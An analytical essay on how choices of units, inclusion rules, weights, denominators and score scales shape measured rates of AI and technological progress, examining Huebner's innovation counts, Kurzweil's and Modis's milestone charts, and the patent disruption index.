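# Choosing which capabilities count when measuring the pace of AI progress

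## What must be chosen before progress can be counted

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain capabilities. A capability here means something an AI system can do at a stated level of success under stated conditions, such as solving eight in ten of a set of exam problems without looking anything up. Researchers estimate the pace by keeping dated lists of achievements, tracking prices and, very commonly, comparing AI models' scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred school mathematics problems scored by the share a model gets right.

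AI companies publish safety thresholds at which they promise to take stronger precautions. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the three main companies all have a threshold that refers to an acceleration in AI progress. Google DeepMind's 2025 version refers to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Nobody can apply such a threshold without an estimate of the historical rate and a way to tell whether the current rate is higher.

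Measuring the pace of AI progress requires deciding what to count, a difficulty that is older than AI. In *Some Difficulties in Measuring Inventive Activity*, Sanders (1962) reviewed how economists and sociologists had tried to measure invention. He found "no commonly accepted unit of measurement for inventions" and judged none of the existing measures satisfactory, even as a crude measure.

### The four choices

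Measuring a rate of progress requires choosing what counts as one item, which items to include, how much weight to give each, and what to divide the total by.

Counting inventions requires deciding what counts as one item. Sanders's example was an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* list of the world's seven greatest inventions, in which the control of fire, writing and tinned food each take one place. Sanders thought the conceptual jump from existing knowledge to the new thing was worth measuring, but accepted that nobody might ever find an objective way to measure it. The choice of unit alone can change a trend. If someone compiling a list counts the telephone as one invention but, because recent records are fuller, counts the smartphone's screen, battery, chip and operating system separately, the recent decade gets four entries and the earlier decade gets one.

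The test that decides which items enter a count is its inclusion rule, and a compiler may never write it down. The danger at this point is selection bias, a distortion that arises because the items in the count differ systematically from those left out. Even a sensible rule can cause it. To establish a trend, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* looks for a benchmark that has scores for enough years and is not close to saturation. Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, as when the top five models all get 97 or 98 questions right out of 100. A benchmark that models mastered within a year of its release cannot pass that test, so the rule tends to admit benchmarks on which models improved slowly. It also shuts out a lot of material. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, computed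 an index of how tightly the top five models cluster on each of 60 language-model benchmarks, and 29 of the 60 came out high or very high. (The index also picks up models that cluster at a low score, so some of the 29 may be stuck rather than finished.)

Even when everyone agrees on which items to include, their weights affect the measured pace of progress. Suppose a benchmark has an easy part and a hard part. Over three years the best model solves 50%, 80% and 90% of the easy part, and 0%, 10% and 40% of the hard part. If the two parts count equally, the combined score rises steadily from 25% to 45% to 65%. If the easy part gets nine tenths of the weight, the scores are 45%, 73% and 85%, and progress appears to slow. If the hard part gets nine tenths, they are 5%, 17% and 45%, and progress appears to speed up. Designers who report only the share of tasks solved also set weights, perhaps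 unintentionally, through the number of easy and hard tasks they write. The same question arises for composite indexes, such as the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combine several benchmarks into a single number.

Dividing a count of achievements by years gives the speed of progress, while dividing it by people or money gives the productivity of the effort. The two can move in opposite directions. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) counted more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but fewer per head of world population. Similarly, if the number of AI results per year doubles while yearly spending triples, progress is faster but results per dollar fall by a third.

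The inputs used to calculate research productivity are also hard to measure. Sanders complained that there were almost no figures on how many people invented things or how much time they spent on it. Inventors in 1952 also had more schooling than those in 1938, so an hour of inventing was not the same input in both years. Sanders expected figures for research spending to be too low for early years, whose figures statisticians had reconstructed afterwards, and too high for recent ones, because companies gained prestige from large research budgets and counted more of their spending as research. If output and actual research spending both stayed constant, these errors would make productivity appear to fall.

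### False decline and false acceleration

Suppose that twenty important achievements occur in every decade, and that someone today compiles a list of those from four past decades. Because importance takes time to show, the compiler recognises 90% of the achievements that are 40 years old, 70% of those that are 30 years old, 50% at 20 years and 25% at 10. The list then has 18, 14, 10 and 5 entries for the successive decades, a fall of almost three quarters, even though the number of important achievements per decade stayed the same.

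| Age of the achievements | Number that occurred | Share recognised | Entries on the list | Share recognised, rates reversed | Entries, rates reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 20 | 90% | 18 | 25% | 5 |
| 30 years | 20 | 70% | 14 | 50% | 10 |
| 20 years | 20 | 50% | 10 | 70% | 14 |
| 10 years | 20 | 25% | 5 | 90% | 18 |

Every entry on the list deserves its place, so checking the entries will not reveal the 33 achievements that the compiler missed. Dividing each decade's figure by its recognition rate would restore the true count of 20, but the compiler can't find the rates without knowing what is missing. The same rates could also hide a boom. If the list showed 10 entries in every decade, the true number per decade would have risen from about 11 to 40.

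The fault in this example is recency truncation, the undercounting of recent items because people have had little time to recognise their importance. A list of important medicines drawn up this year will miss some that came on sale last year, since doctors have yet to learn all their uses. One way to detect the fault is to make a new list ten years later. The decade that had 5 entries will then have 10, and the newest decade will have 5. The slump will have moved to the newest decade, which a real decline would not do. Another way is to count each decade's entries on a list made ten years after that decade. The count would be 5 for each of the four decades, provided that compilers at every date were equally quick to see what was important.

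If the rates are reversed, so that the compiler recalls 90% of the newest achievements and 25% of the oldest, the same steady stream gives 5, 10, 14 and 18, and looks like an acceleration. A compiler who worked from memory or news coverage would be likely to make this error. Some evidence suggests that people do remember this way, though it doesn't concern technology. Liu et al. (2009) describe a "huge recency effect" in a 2005 survey that asked six Asian and six Western samples to name events and people from world history: more than two thirds of the answers came from the past 100 years. Those answers were overwhelmingly about politics and war, and a century with two world wars may really have had more than its share of important events. The survey therefore makes the direction of the error plausible but doesn't provide a recognition rate that could be used to correct it.

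Either pattern can come from hindsight bias, which here means the distortion that arises when a compiler chooses or weighs items by what people know or remember later. A list of AI milestones written today would almost certainly include the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design current language models are based on, but a list written in December 2017 might well have left it out. Psychologists use the term more narrowly, to mean that people who know how something turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than people who don't know do. Baruch Fischhoff reported this tendency in 1975, but FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat his experiment, of which one succeeded and two failed. The distortion in lists doesn't depend on whether his result holds, since a compiler can pick items for their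 later fame without misjudging any probability.

False declines of this general sort have appeared in published work. In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that patents were becoming less disruptive. Their index runs from −1 to 1 and is high when later patents cite a given patent without also citing its predecessors. Its average fell from 0.39 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, pointed out that the calculation dropped all citations to patents from before 1976. A patent from 1980 could therefore lose all its recorded predecessors and look disruptive for that reason alone. With the old citations restored, the average fell from 0.09 to 0.05, so the omission had produced 88% of the reported fall. This differs from recency truncation because the missing data were old rather than recent, but in both cases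 the share of evidence lost changes with the date, and that change can be mistaken for a trend.

### Why speed needs a stronger scale than rank

Scores bring a further problem even when nobody disputes the items or the weights. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing their meaning. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order carries meaning, so any change that preserves the order is harmless. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured, and only changes of the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, preserve this property. Temperature is the usual example, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps stay equal after conversion to Fahrenheit. Stevens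 also gave a quick test. If the numbers would serve their purpose just as well after being squared, they do not form an interval scale.

A leaderboard needs only an ordinal scale, since squaring every score leaves the models in the same order. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classifies leaderboard ranks as ordinal. Its example of an interval scale in AI is a "hypothetical" capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together. Perrier adds that it may not even be possible to order two systems when one is better at some tasks and worse at others.

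A claim that progress is accelerating depends on the scale used for the scores as well as on their order. Suppose the scores for three successive years are 10, 20 and 35. On the original scale, the gains are 10 and then 15, so progress has sped up. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, where one unit is one doubling, the scores become 3.32, 4.32 and 5.13. The gains are then 1.00 and 0.81, so progress has slowed down. The order of the three years is the same on both scales.

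In symbols, the change in speed is (*s*₃ − *s*₂) − (*s*₂ − *s*₁). If each score *s* is replaced with *as* + *b*, where *a* is positive, the *b*s cancel and *a* multiplies the whole expression, so its sign doesn't change. Other order-preserving changes, such as taking logarithms or squares, can change the sign. For any rising series of scores, there is one order-preserving scale on which it speeds up and another on which it slows down. The order of the scores therefore can't settle whether progress is accelerating, however many years of data there are.

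The same results can show progress slowing down or speeding up, depending on the measure. Scores of 80, 90 and 96 out of 100 show gains of 10 and then 6, which looks like a slowdown. But the same models failed 20, 10 and then 4 times in a hundred, so failures first halved and then fell by more than half. For someone who has to clean up after each failure, progress has sped up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two software engineers. One checks the code after every few hours' worth of work and wants it to be right more often, a rate that can't exceed 100%. The other wants an AI agent to complete longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no ceiling. The paper proves that when developers increase computing power at different exponential rates, the gap between their models eventually vanishes on any measure with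 a ceiling but persists on many measures without one. A ceiling also forces measured progress to slow, since yearly gains on a 100-point score can't add up to more than 100. Fogelson and colleagues also observe that developers often choose metrics for ranking models correctly, typically without requiring the size of the differences to mean anything.

School test data show how much the choice of scale can matter. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, asked whether the gap in reading scores between Black and white American pupils grows in the first years of school. The gap grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade on the published scale of one of their two surveys. Bond and Lang then tried other scales that kept every pupil in the same order. On some the gap didn't grow, and on others it grew twice as much.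 The third-grade gap varied much less, staying between 0.5 and 0.7.

They saw three ways to respond. The first is to draw only the conclusions that hold on every scale, which may be few. The second is to assume a shape for the distribution of the underlying ability, though they saw little justification for this. The third is to tie the scores to something people care about for its own sake, such as later earnings. For AI, this would mean tying scores to quantities such as hours of work or money.

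*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that a benchmark for tracking speed only has to capture how fast AI capabilities change, not their level, so it can be informative even if it misses some dimensions of real-world performance. That seems fair if the missing dimensions move roughly in step with the rest. But comparing rates requires more of the benchmark's scale than comparing levels, because the scale must not only rank systems in the right order but also make a one-point gain represent the same amount of progress wherever it occurs.

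The questions to ask of any measure of AI progress are who chose the items, when, what they knew at the time, and whether another reasonable choice would reverse the trend. The alternative has to be reasonable because some order-preserving scale will reverse any trend. Failures per hundred attempts is a reasonable scale because many people care about that number, while the cube of a percentage probably isn't.

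## Counts of inventions and the claim of a slowdown

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California, published a count of innovations per person that peaked in 1873 and fell through the twentieth century. Adler (2005) reported in *Entering a dark age of innovation* that Huebner began the work after noticing that advances were arriving more slowly than people had predicted and wondering whether technology had a limit.

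Huebner took his data from *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), in which Bunch and Hellemans list 8,583 important events. He excluded everything before the end of the Dark Ages, leaving 7,198 events, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. He took the result to represent how much new technology an average person develops in a year.

### A bell curve with a ceiling

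Huebner meant an economic limit on technology. People could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, for instance, but it wouldn't pay. Huebner reasoned that if technology had no limit, each new technology would give people more to build on, and the rate of innovation per person would rise exponentially. If technology had a limit, the rate would follow a bell curve, peaking halfway to the limit and then falling towards zero.

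Huebner started from the ordinary bell curve of statistics and assumed that a larger population makes it taller and narrower. This gave the formula

*r* = *k*₁ · *P*^(*k*₂) · exp{ −*k*₃ · [*P*^(*k*₂) · (*t* − *μ*)]² }

Here *r* is the number of events per year per billion people, *P* is the world's population in billions, *t* is the calendar year, and "exp" means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in the braces. The remaining symbols are constants, which Huebner fitted to the yearly figures from 1453 to 2003 by least squares. The fitted centre of the bell, *μ*, is 1832. The constant *k*₁ (15.11) sets the height and *k*₃ (0.00001732) sets the width. The constant *k*₂ (0.3078) sets the effect of population, so that doubling the population makes the bell 1.24 times as tall and narrows it by the same factor.

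For the year 2000, *P* is 6.12 and *P*^(*k*₂) is about 1.75, so the bell's height is 15.11 × 1.75, or 26.4. The year 2000 is 168 years past the bell's centre, which makes the exponent about −1.49, and *e*^(−1.49) is 0.225. Multiplying 26.4 by 0.225 gives 5.9 events per billion people.

The curve peaks in 1873, later than its centre, because population was growing. The highest decade in the data was around 1845. To find the economic limit, Huebner multiplied the rate by population and added up the events over all time, past and future. By 2004 the world had reached 85% of that total, and he projected 90% for 2018 and 95% for 2038. On these figures, only about 1,300 more events of the kind Bunch and Hellemans listed would ever happen.

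Huebner wrote that the model with a limit fitted the data best. But he fitted the bell curve to five and a half centuries of data, while he fitted the exponential curve used for comparison to his own bell-based curve, and only up to 1873. Other shapes are also possible, since the rate could level off or fall much more slowly than it rose.

The formula also has the odd implication that, if population never changed, the total number of events would be proportional to population. A world that always had one billion people would produce about 6,400 events, and one that always had six billion would produce about 39,000. This is because the total is the population times the area under the curve of *r*, and that area is the same for any constant population, since the bell narrows exactly as much as it grows taller. Huebner gave no reason why six times as many people should have six times as much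 technology to find, though a bigger market might well make more inventions worth developing.

Theodore Modis, a Swiss physicist and futurologist, agreed that exponential growth couldn't last but didn't expect a collapse. He told Adler that the world was at the peak of its rate of change, with as much change ahead as behind. That puts the world 50% of the way through, compared with Huebner's estimate of 85%. In a published reply, *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), Modis wrote that the people who produce innovations are a declining percentage of the world's population. This could happen without any limit on technology, for example if population grew fastest where few people had the schooling or money to invent.

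Modis's *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links innovation to the rate of population growth. It proposes that a fall in the growth rate leads to a fall in innovation 25 years later, with milestones arriving at longer intervals. Modis concedes that the paper's observations don't prove this. Huebner dates the peak in population growth to 1963, so Modis's rule would start the decline in innovation around 1988, more than a century after Huebner's peak in innovation.

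### What dividing by population does

Although the twentieth century had more listed events than the nineteenth, the ratio fell between the two because its denominator grew. Evaluating the fitted formula for five different years shows this.

| Year | World population (billions) | Fitted events per year per billion people | Fitted events per year | Share of events the list must have missed if the true rate stayed at its 1873 level |
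|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 21 | – |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 26 | under 1% |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 | 17% |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 41 | 42% |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 36 | 62% |

Between 1900 and 2000 the rate per head fell by 62%, while the number of events per year rose by about 42%. The fitted number of events falls only after about 1980, and recency truncation would be worst in those last two decades because they are closest to the book's publication.

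Huebner concluded that "the pace of technological development will diminish with each passing year". But he used the rate of innovation per head, which measures productivity rather than pace. For the twentieth century, it could show at most that each innovation was taking more people.

Even for that purpose, world population is a poor measure of effort. Suppose half a billion people in rich countries keep producing 20 events a year while the population of poor countries, which produce none, grows from one billion to five. The world rate drops from 13.3 events per billion people to 3.6, although nobody has become less inventive. Huebner offered a second series, US patents per US resident, partly to avoid this problem.

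He also argued that dividing by population was a conservative choice, because world income per head grew 9.62-fold in the twentieth century and population only 3.77-fold. Dividing by income per head would have made the decline 2.55 times as large. The arithmetic is right, but it is strange to divide the whole world's events by the income of one average person. Spending on research or the number of researchers would be a better denominator for measuring productivity. Both probably grew faster than population too, so Huebner's claim that innovation has become harder may still hold with either one, if the count of events is sound.

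Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley (2021), in *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?*, summarise the objections of three critics, Modis, John Smart and Coates. The critics held that adjusting for population fundamentally distorted the picture, and that nobody can measure innovation objectively. Huebner published rebuttals in 2005 and 2006. Kavanagh and colleagues found merit in the criticisms but did not try to settle the dispute. How innovation ought to vary with population is still an open question. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, economists studying where significant innovations have come from throughout history, ask whether the volume of innovation is proportional to population at all.

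### Events chosen by two people in 2004

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to accelerate, told Adler that Huebner had used "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events". In his paper, Huebner defended using such a list by comparing it to a historical list of important products that economists might use if they had no dollar values for output. Choosing the products would require subjective judgement, but he argued that the list would still be useful if the compiler applied the same criteria throughout.

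The defence works against a bias that stays constant over time. If Bunch and Hellemans gave astronomy too much weight and farming too little, but did so equally for every century, the trend could still be right, as long as astronomy's true share of innovation stayed about the same. The defence doesn't work against recency truncation, because "important, as far as anyone could tell in 2004" can be applied consistently and still favour inventions from 1895 over those from 1995.

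The last column of the table shows roughly how large this error would have to be. The fitted rate hardly changed between 1873 and 1900, and by 1950 it had dropped by only a sixth. Nearly three quarters of the fall to 2000 came after 1950. The decline up to 1950 would disappear if the compilers had missed about one event in six from around that year, and the whole decline would disappear if they had missed more than six in ten from around 2000. That share is large but not absurd for events only a few years old. Nobody has measured the share they missed, so the size of the later decline is unknown.

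Another answer to Kurzweil is that different compilers get similar results. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, in 2012 Woodley compared Huebner's numbers with three other indices of development and found that they correlated well. The correlation with data from *Human Accomplishment*, a survey by the sociologist Charles Murray, was 0.865, where 1 is a perfect correlation. City AM's *Innovation alarm bells should not be ignored* adds that Murray also found a decline per head between 1850 and 1950.

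This counts against the idea that Bunch and Hellemans's personal taste produced the whole pattern. Murray's data end in 1950, half a century before that book came out, so his events had also had time to become known. But because the data end in 1950, they can't confirm the steep part of Huebner's decline.

Agreement between lists also does not remove any bias they share. In the earlier example, there were 20 achievements in every decade, and a compiler recognised 18, 14, 10 and 5 of them in successive decades. If a second compiler writes a longer book, with twice as many achievements to find but the same recognition rates, the entries number 36, 28, 20 and 10. The two lists correlate perfectly, yet both show a decline that never happened. Historians who learned from the same textbooks may well share recognition rates.

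A common denominator can have the same effect. If one list had 20 entries every decade and another had 40, dividing both by a growing population would make both decline, and the resulting series would correlate perfectly. A correlation over several centuries also mostly reflects the broad shape of the series, so it is a weak test of whether they agree over any particular fifty years.

Other kinds of evidence support a slowdown, but not at the date Huebner gives. Kavanagh and colleagues cite the economist Robert Gordon, who found that US productivity growth was fastest between 1928 and 1950, at least 55 years after Huebner's peak, and slow again after 1972.

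### Space shuttles and other units

Huebner thought his figures understated the decline, because recent entries were more often improvements to existing technology. His example was the space shuttle, whose missions between 1981 and 2003 have 37 separate entries in Bunch and Hellemans. The first flight demonstrated something new, but one could regard the rest as double counting.

Those entries average 1.6 a year, and the fitted curve has about 40 events a year in that period, so deleting every shuttle entry would lower the recent rate by about 4%. To show that minor entries are more common in recent decades, Huebner would have needed to count them in earlier decades too, and the paper has no such count. Even a careful count would be difficult, because an early invention looks fundamental partly due to what people later built on it.

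The example also weakens the defence of subjective lists. Bunch and Hellemans applied the same criteria throughout only if they treated the early steamships and locomotives as generously as the shuttle. If they recorded too many minor events in recent decades and also missed important ones, the two errors bias the trend in opposite directions, and the shuttle entries do not show which is larger.

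The underlying problem is the lack of an agreed unit of invention, which economists were already complaining about in 1962. One question they raised was how to count an invention that two people make independently. It adds one item to the stock of technology, but the inventive work was done twice. Huebner wanted to know how much an average person invents, but history books normally record an invention once, however many people made it. If duplication becomes more common as the number of inventors grows, output per person will appear to fall even when every inventor is as productive as before.

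Economists have since proposed measuring more than one property of an innovation, and *How Innovative Are Innovations?* argues for recording novelty separately from impact. The fifteenth shuttle mission, for example, might score low for novelty but high for impact because of its scientific results. A single list of "important" events combines the two properties, so it can't record both scores.

Lists of social inventions are no easier to standardise. Kavanagh and colleagues mention a 1933 list by Ogburn and Gilfillan with 50 entries, among them basketball, the passport and the League of Nations. They concluded that such a list could not be used to measure a rate of change.

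Some charts openly change what they count partway through. *Inventive processes in nature* plots innovations per billion people through history. Its first seven points are counts from a timeline of inventions, while the last two are estimated from patent applications, on the assumption that 2% of them see any real use. The 2% comes from dividing about 40,000 patents granted in all three of the US, the European Union and Japan by 1.76 million patent filings. Assuming 4% instead would double the last two points and leave the first seven unchanged, so any trend between the two parts of the chart depends on the assumed share.

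### Patents per head

Patents seem to solve the problem of deciding what counts as one invention, since the US Patent Office issues a definite number each year. Huebner tracked the number issued to US residents since 1790, relative to the US population. This rate peaked in 1916, 43 years after the peak in listed events. Huebner took this as further evidence of a limit because the rate followed a bell curve more closely than an exponential one.

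The curve was not very bell-shaped. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) described a fall by half between 1915 and 1985, then a recovery to 75% of the 1915 level by 1999. Huebner noted the upswing but plotted ten-year averages, the last covering 1990 to 1999. Because the level rose during that decade, the average was lower than the level at the end.

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, re-examined the Patent Office and census figures for a review of Huebner's paper. He found that patents per head had returned to 95% of their peak, which he dated to 1914. Smart used different Patent Office tables from Huebner's, so some of the difference between 75% and 95% may come from the tables rather than the extra years. Even so, patents per head should not be recovering if invention has used up most of its possibilities.

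The recovery is weak evidence of more invention, however. The Adam Smith Institute points out that patent laws changed a great deal over the period, and a legal change can alter how many patents people obtain for the same amount of inventing. This applies to the fall after 1916 as much as to the later rise, so the patent series can't rescue either side. (Later researchers have tried to correct patent records for such changes.)

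### Inventions inside larger systems

Smart accepted Huebner's findings, Adler reports. His main objection was that innovation could appear to slow down while it was speeding up, because more and more of it takes place "under the hood", where chroniclers are less likely to notice it. A modern car depends on a vast amount of computing in its design, supply chain and factory, but hardly anybody regards each step as an innovation. Bailey illustrated the point with the Model T Ford and the Toyota Prius, which contain very different technologies but can fall under a single entry for the automobile in a list of inventions.

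Smart suggested in his review that innovation might also escape notice because people who already have enough housing and transport turn to needs such as entertainment, status and social interaction, where improvements are hard to quantify.

Huebner replied that it made no difference whether people or machines did the innovating, and that anything the chroniclers of technology didn't notice was probably minor. This comes close to defining an important event as one that gets into the chronicle, in which case Bunch and Hellemans could never have missed one. The reply also fits badly with his complaint about the shuttle, where he thought the chroniclers had noticed 36 events too many. A launch has a date, a crew and press coverage, while a gradual improvement in engine control has none of these, so chroniclers may record minor events that are easy to notice and miss important ones that aren't.

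But Smart's argument can protect belief in acceleration from any evidence, because someone can always suppose that enough hidden innovation took place to reverse a list's trend. To support his view, Smart needed an independent measure of what the hidden innovations achieved.

Eric Drexler, who developed some of the key ideas of nanotechnology, suggested that Adler track particular capabilities, such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation. An improvement inside a car or a computer then counts if it makes the machine faster or cheaper, even if historians don't know about it. Drexler added that some of these capabilities had followed exponential trends and some had not. This approach removes the need to list inventions, but someone must still choose which capabilities to track.

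### The dates that have passed

Huebner's projection that technology would reach 90% of its limit in 2018 is impossible to check, because the limit is the area under the fitted curve, including the future part, and nobody can observe it separately.

The projected rate of innovation is closer to being testable. Huebner's curve falls below three events per billion people per year in 2024, or roughly 24 events that year for a world population of about 8.1 billion. He equated that rate with the highest of the Dark Ages, but told Adler that he was "certainly not predicting that the dark ages will reoccur", since a much larger population would still produce far more innovations in total.

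Testing that number would require extending Bunch and Hellemans's list by the same criteria, which were their own judgement. Other compilers could count 24 events or 240, depending on how minor an event they included. They could calibrate their judgement by first trying to reproduce the original entries for a decade such as the 1970s. A list made now would still be subject to recency truncation, so a fair test of the 2024 figure is some decades away.

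## Other records of invention and how they were corrected

Huebner's count of innovations per person fell through the twentieth century, but other lists of important events seem to show change speeding up. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used such lists to argue that progress is accelerating towards a "singularity", which he expects in 2045, when change will be so rapid that people today can hardly see past it.

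### Milestones that seem to arrive faster

Kurzweil's chart plots "canonical milestones", major turning points drawn from several combined lists. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal steps multiply the number of years by the same factor. The points fall close to a straight line, with very long gaps between the oldest milestones and short ones between the newest.

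The data came from Modis (2002), who drew a different conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he collected thirteen sets of milestones between the big bang and the present. He fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic one, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off. He preferred the logistic, which implied that change had already reached its fastest rate. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* observes that the same points can fit either the first half of an S-curve or the run-up to a singularity. Modis later wrote that the uncertainties were too great to take the fits seriously.

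The latest version, in Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, has 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which Modis dates to 2023. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all 14 are equally important, so the complexity each adds is a constant divided by the time until the next milestone. The Renaissance, followed after 287 years by the industrial revolution, gets 1/287, or 0.003. The internet, which he dates to 1995, gets 1/28, or 0.036. These "complexity" values therefore depend only on the dates. A bell-shaped curve fitted to them peaks between the internet and AI, and puts the next milestone around 2050.

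The dates of the last few milestones largely determine whether there is a peak. The entry for AI also includes big data and social media, which hundreds of millions of people were already using in 2010. If Modis had dated the entry to 2010, the last three gaps would be 46, 46 and 15 years instead of 46, 46 and 28, which looks more like acceleration than a peak.

Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone has also changed. Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* pointed out that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. On the logistic trend, the next milestone would come around 2033 and might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In the 2026 list, AI belongs to the 2023 milestone, while nanotechnology and bioengineering belong to the one expected around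 2050. Someone who favoured the exponential trend could have counted the smartphone as the 2008 milestone and deep learning as the 2015 one.

### Memory as an explanation

Modis's 14 dates follow a regular pattern. For each of the twelve milestones before the internet, the gap to the next milestone is between 38% and 75% of the earlier one's age in 2023.

| Milestone | Years before 2023 | Years until the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
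|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 700,023 | 400,000 | 57% |
| Earliest rock art | 40,023 | 29,930 | 75% |
| Wheel and writing | 5,473 | 2,914 | 53% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 510 | 287 | 56% |
| Modern physics | 120 | 46 | 38% |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 74 | 46 | 62% |

If the gap to the next milestone is always about the same share of a milestone's age, the points on a chart like Kurzweil's must lie near a straight line. If *g* = *ct*, where *g* is the gap, *t* is the age and *c* is a constant, then log *g* = log *t* + log *c*, which is a line with a slope of 1. The gap also can't be larger than the age, because the next milestone must already have happened to be listed, so no point can lie above the diagonal, whatever the history.

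A line like this can appear without any acceleration. Suppose that one important event has happened every year for the past 1,024 years, but people remember only those from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 years ago. Their list has 11 entries, and the gaps shrink from 512 years to 1. The chart shows a perfectly straight line even though the rate of events never changed. People who remembered in the same way 500 years ago would have drawn the same line, ending in their own time.

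Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already asked whether such trends merely connect arbitrarily chosen dots. In 2006 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested more specifically, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, that people and societies give equal space in memory to periods that double in length as they go further back. On this account, the events of two to four lifetimes ago get about as much space as those of four to eight lifetimes ago.

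Schmidhuber made the suggestion about his own list. It starts about 41,000 years before 2040 (2⁹ lifetimes of 80 years), when modern humans began to spread from Africa. Each later interval is half as long as the one before, and the dates fit to within about 10%. Schmidhuber warned that because he was born in 1963 and would like to see history converge while he was alive, he might have found patterns that suited him and ignored others.

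Schmidhuber also imagined a historian in 1525 looking back at Western printing (around 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 96 years and history would converge in 1540. He noted that Kurzweil's historians were all contemporaries who might share a bias towards their own time. But Schmidhuber's historian is imaginary, and a real test would need lists that people actually wrote in earlier centuries.

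Kurzweil answers the charge of picking convenient events by saying that other people compiled the 15 lists. But *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) explains that the lists weren't independent. Fourteen came from Modis's own articles. One of those consisted of his own guesses, and another, from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, had no dates, so Modis supplied them. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. The fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others. Only Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar covered the whole period with its own dates. Even independent compilers would share a habit of memory if it is common to people in general.

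Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) printed Kurzweil's emailed reply to a blogger who had extended the chart's line into the future. Kurzweil wrote that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that his forecasts relied on charts with an ordinary time axis and on an analysis of the physical limits of computing. His reply is fair, but it means that the milestones give little support to any particular date.

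The acceleration may still be real, since a world of eight billion people surely invents more in a year than a world of a few million did. But the chart would show a straight line whether or not invention had accelerated.

### A score for disruptive patents

Patents and scientific papers cite earlier work, and databases record these citations, so researchers can check how much missing data distort a trend. The disruption index that Park, Leahey and Funk used in 2023 starts from the patents that one patent cites, its predecessors. It then sorts the later patents, usually those of the next five years, by what they cite:

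CD = (*N*_F − *N*_B) / (*N*_F + *N*_B + *N*_R)

*N*_F is the number of later patents that cite the patent but none of its predecessors, *N*_B is the number that cite both, and *N*_R is the number that cite only predecessors. The idea is that a disruptive invention makes older work less relevant, so people stop citing that work.

Suppose four later patents cite only the patent in question, two cite it along with a predecessor, and four cite only predecessors. The index is (4 − 2)/10, or 0.2. If the database leaves out the predecessors, the two patents that cited both appear to cite only the patent in question, and the four that cited only predecessors are no longer counted. The index becomes 6/6, or 1, the highest possible score.

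Park and colleagues computed the index for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) summarises their finding as a fall in average disruptiveness of around 90%, to values close to zero. The series covered 1945 to 2010 for papers and 1980 to 2010 for patents.

### Putting the old citations back

The original calculation omitted citations to patents from before 1976, which affected some patents far more than others. One patent in the reanalysis by Macher and colleagues, issued in 1980, cites 13 patents published between 1958 and 1974, and the calculation counted none of them. Another, issued in 2003, cites 11 patents published between 1987 and 2001, all of which the calculation counted.

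The public patent database that both teams used includes citations to patents from before 1976, but not the patents. Macher and colleagues put those citations back, which raised the total number of citations for 1980 to 2010 from 35.2 million to 42.6 million. With them included, the average index fell by 0.04 instead of 0.34.

They then tried two other cut-offs, dropping citations to patents from before 1986 and from before 1996. Each time, the index fell steeply in the years just after the cut-off and then approached the series calculated without one. The timing of a real decline in invention wouldn't depend on the cut-off. The distortion was greatest for mechanical patents and smallest for information technology, probably because mechanical patents more often cite old ones.

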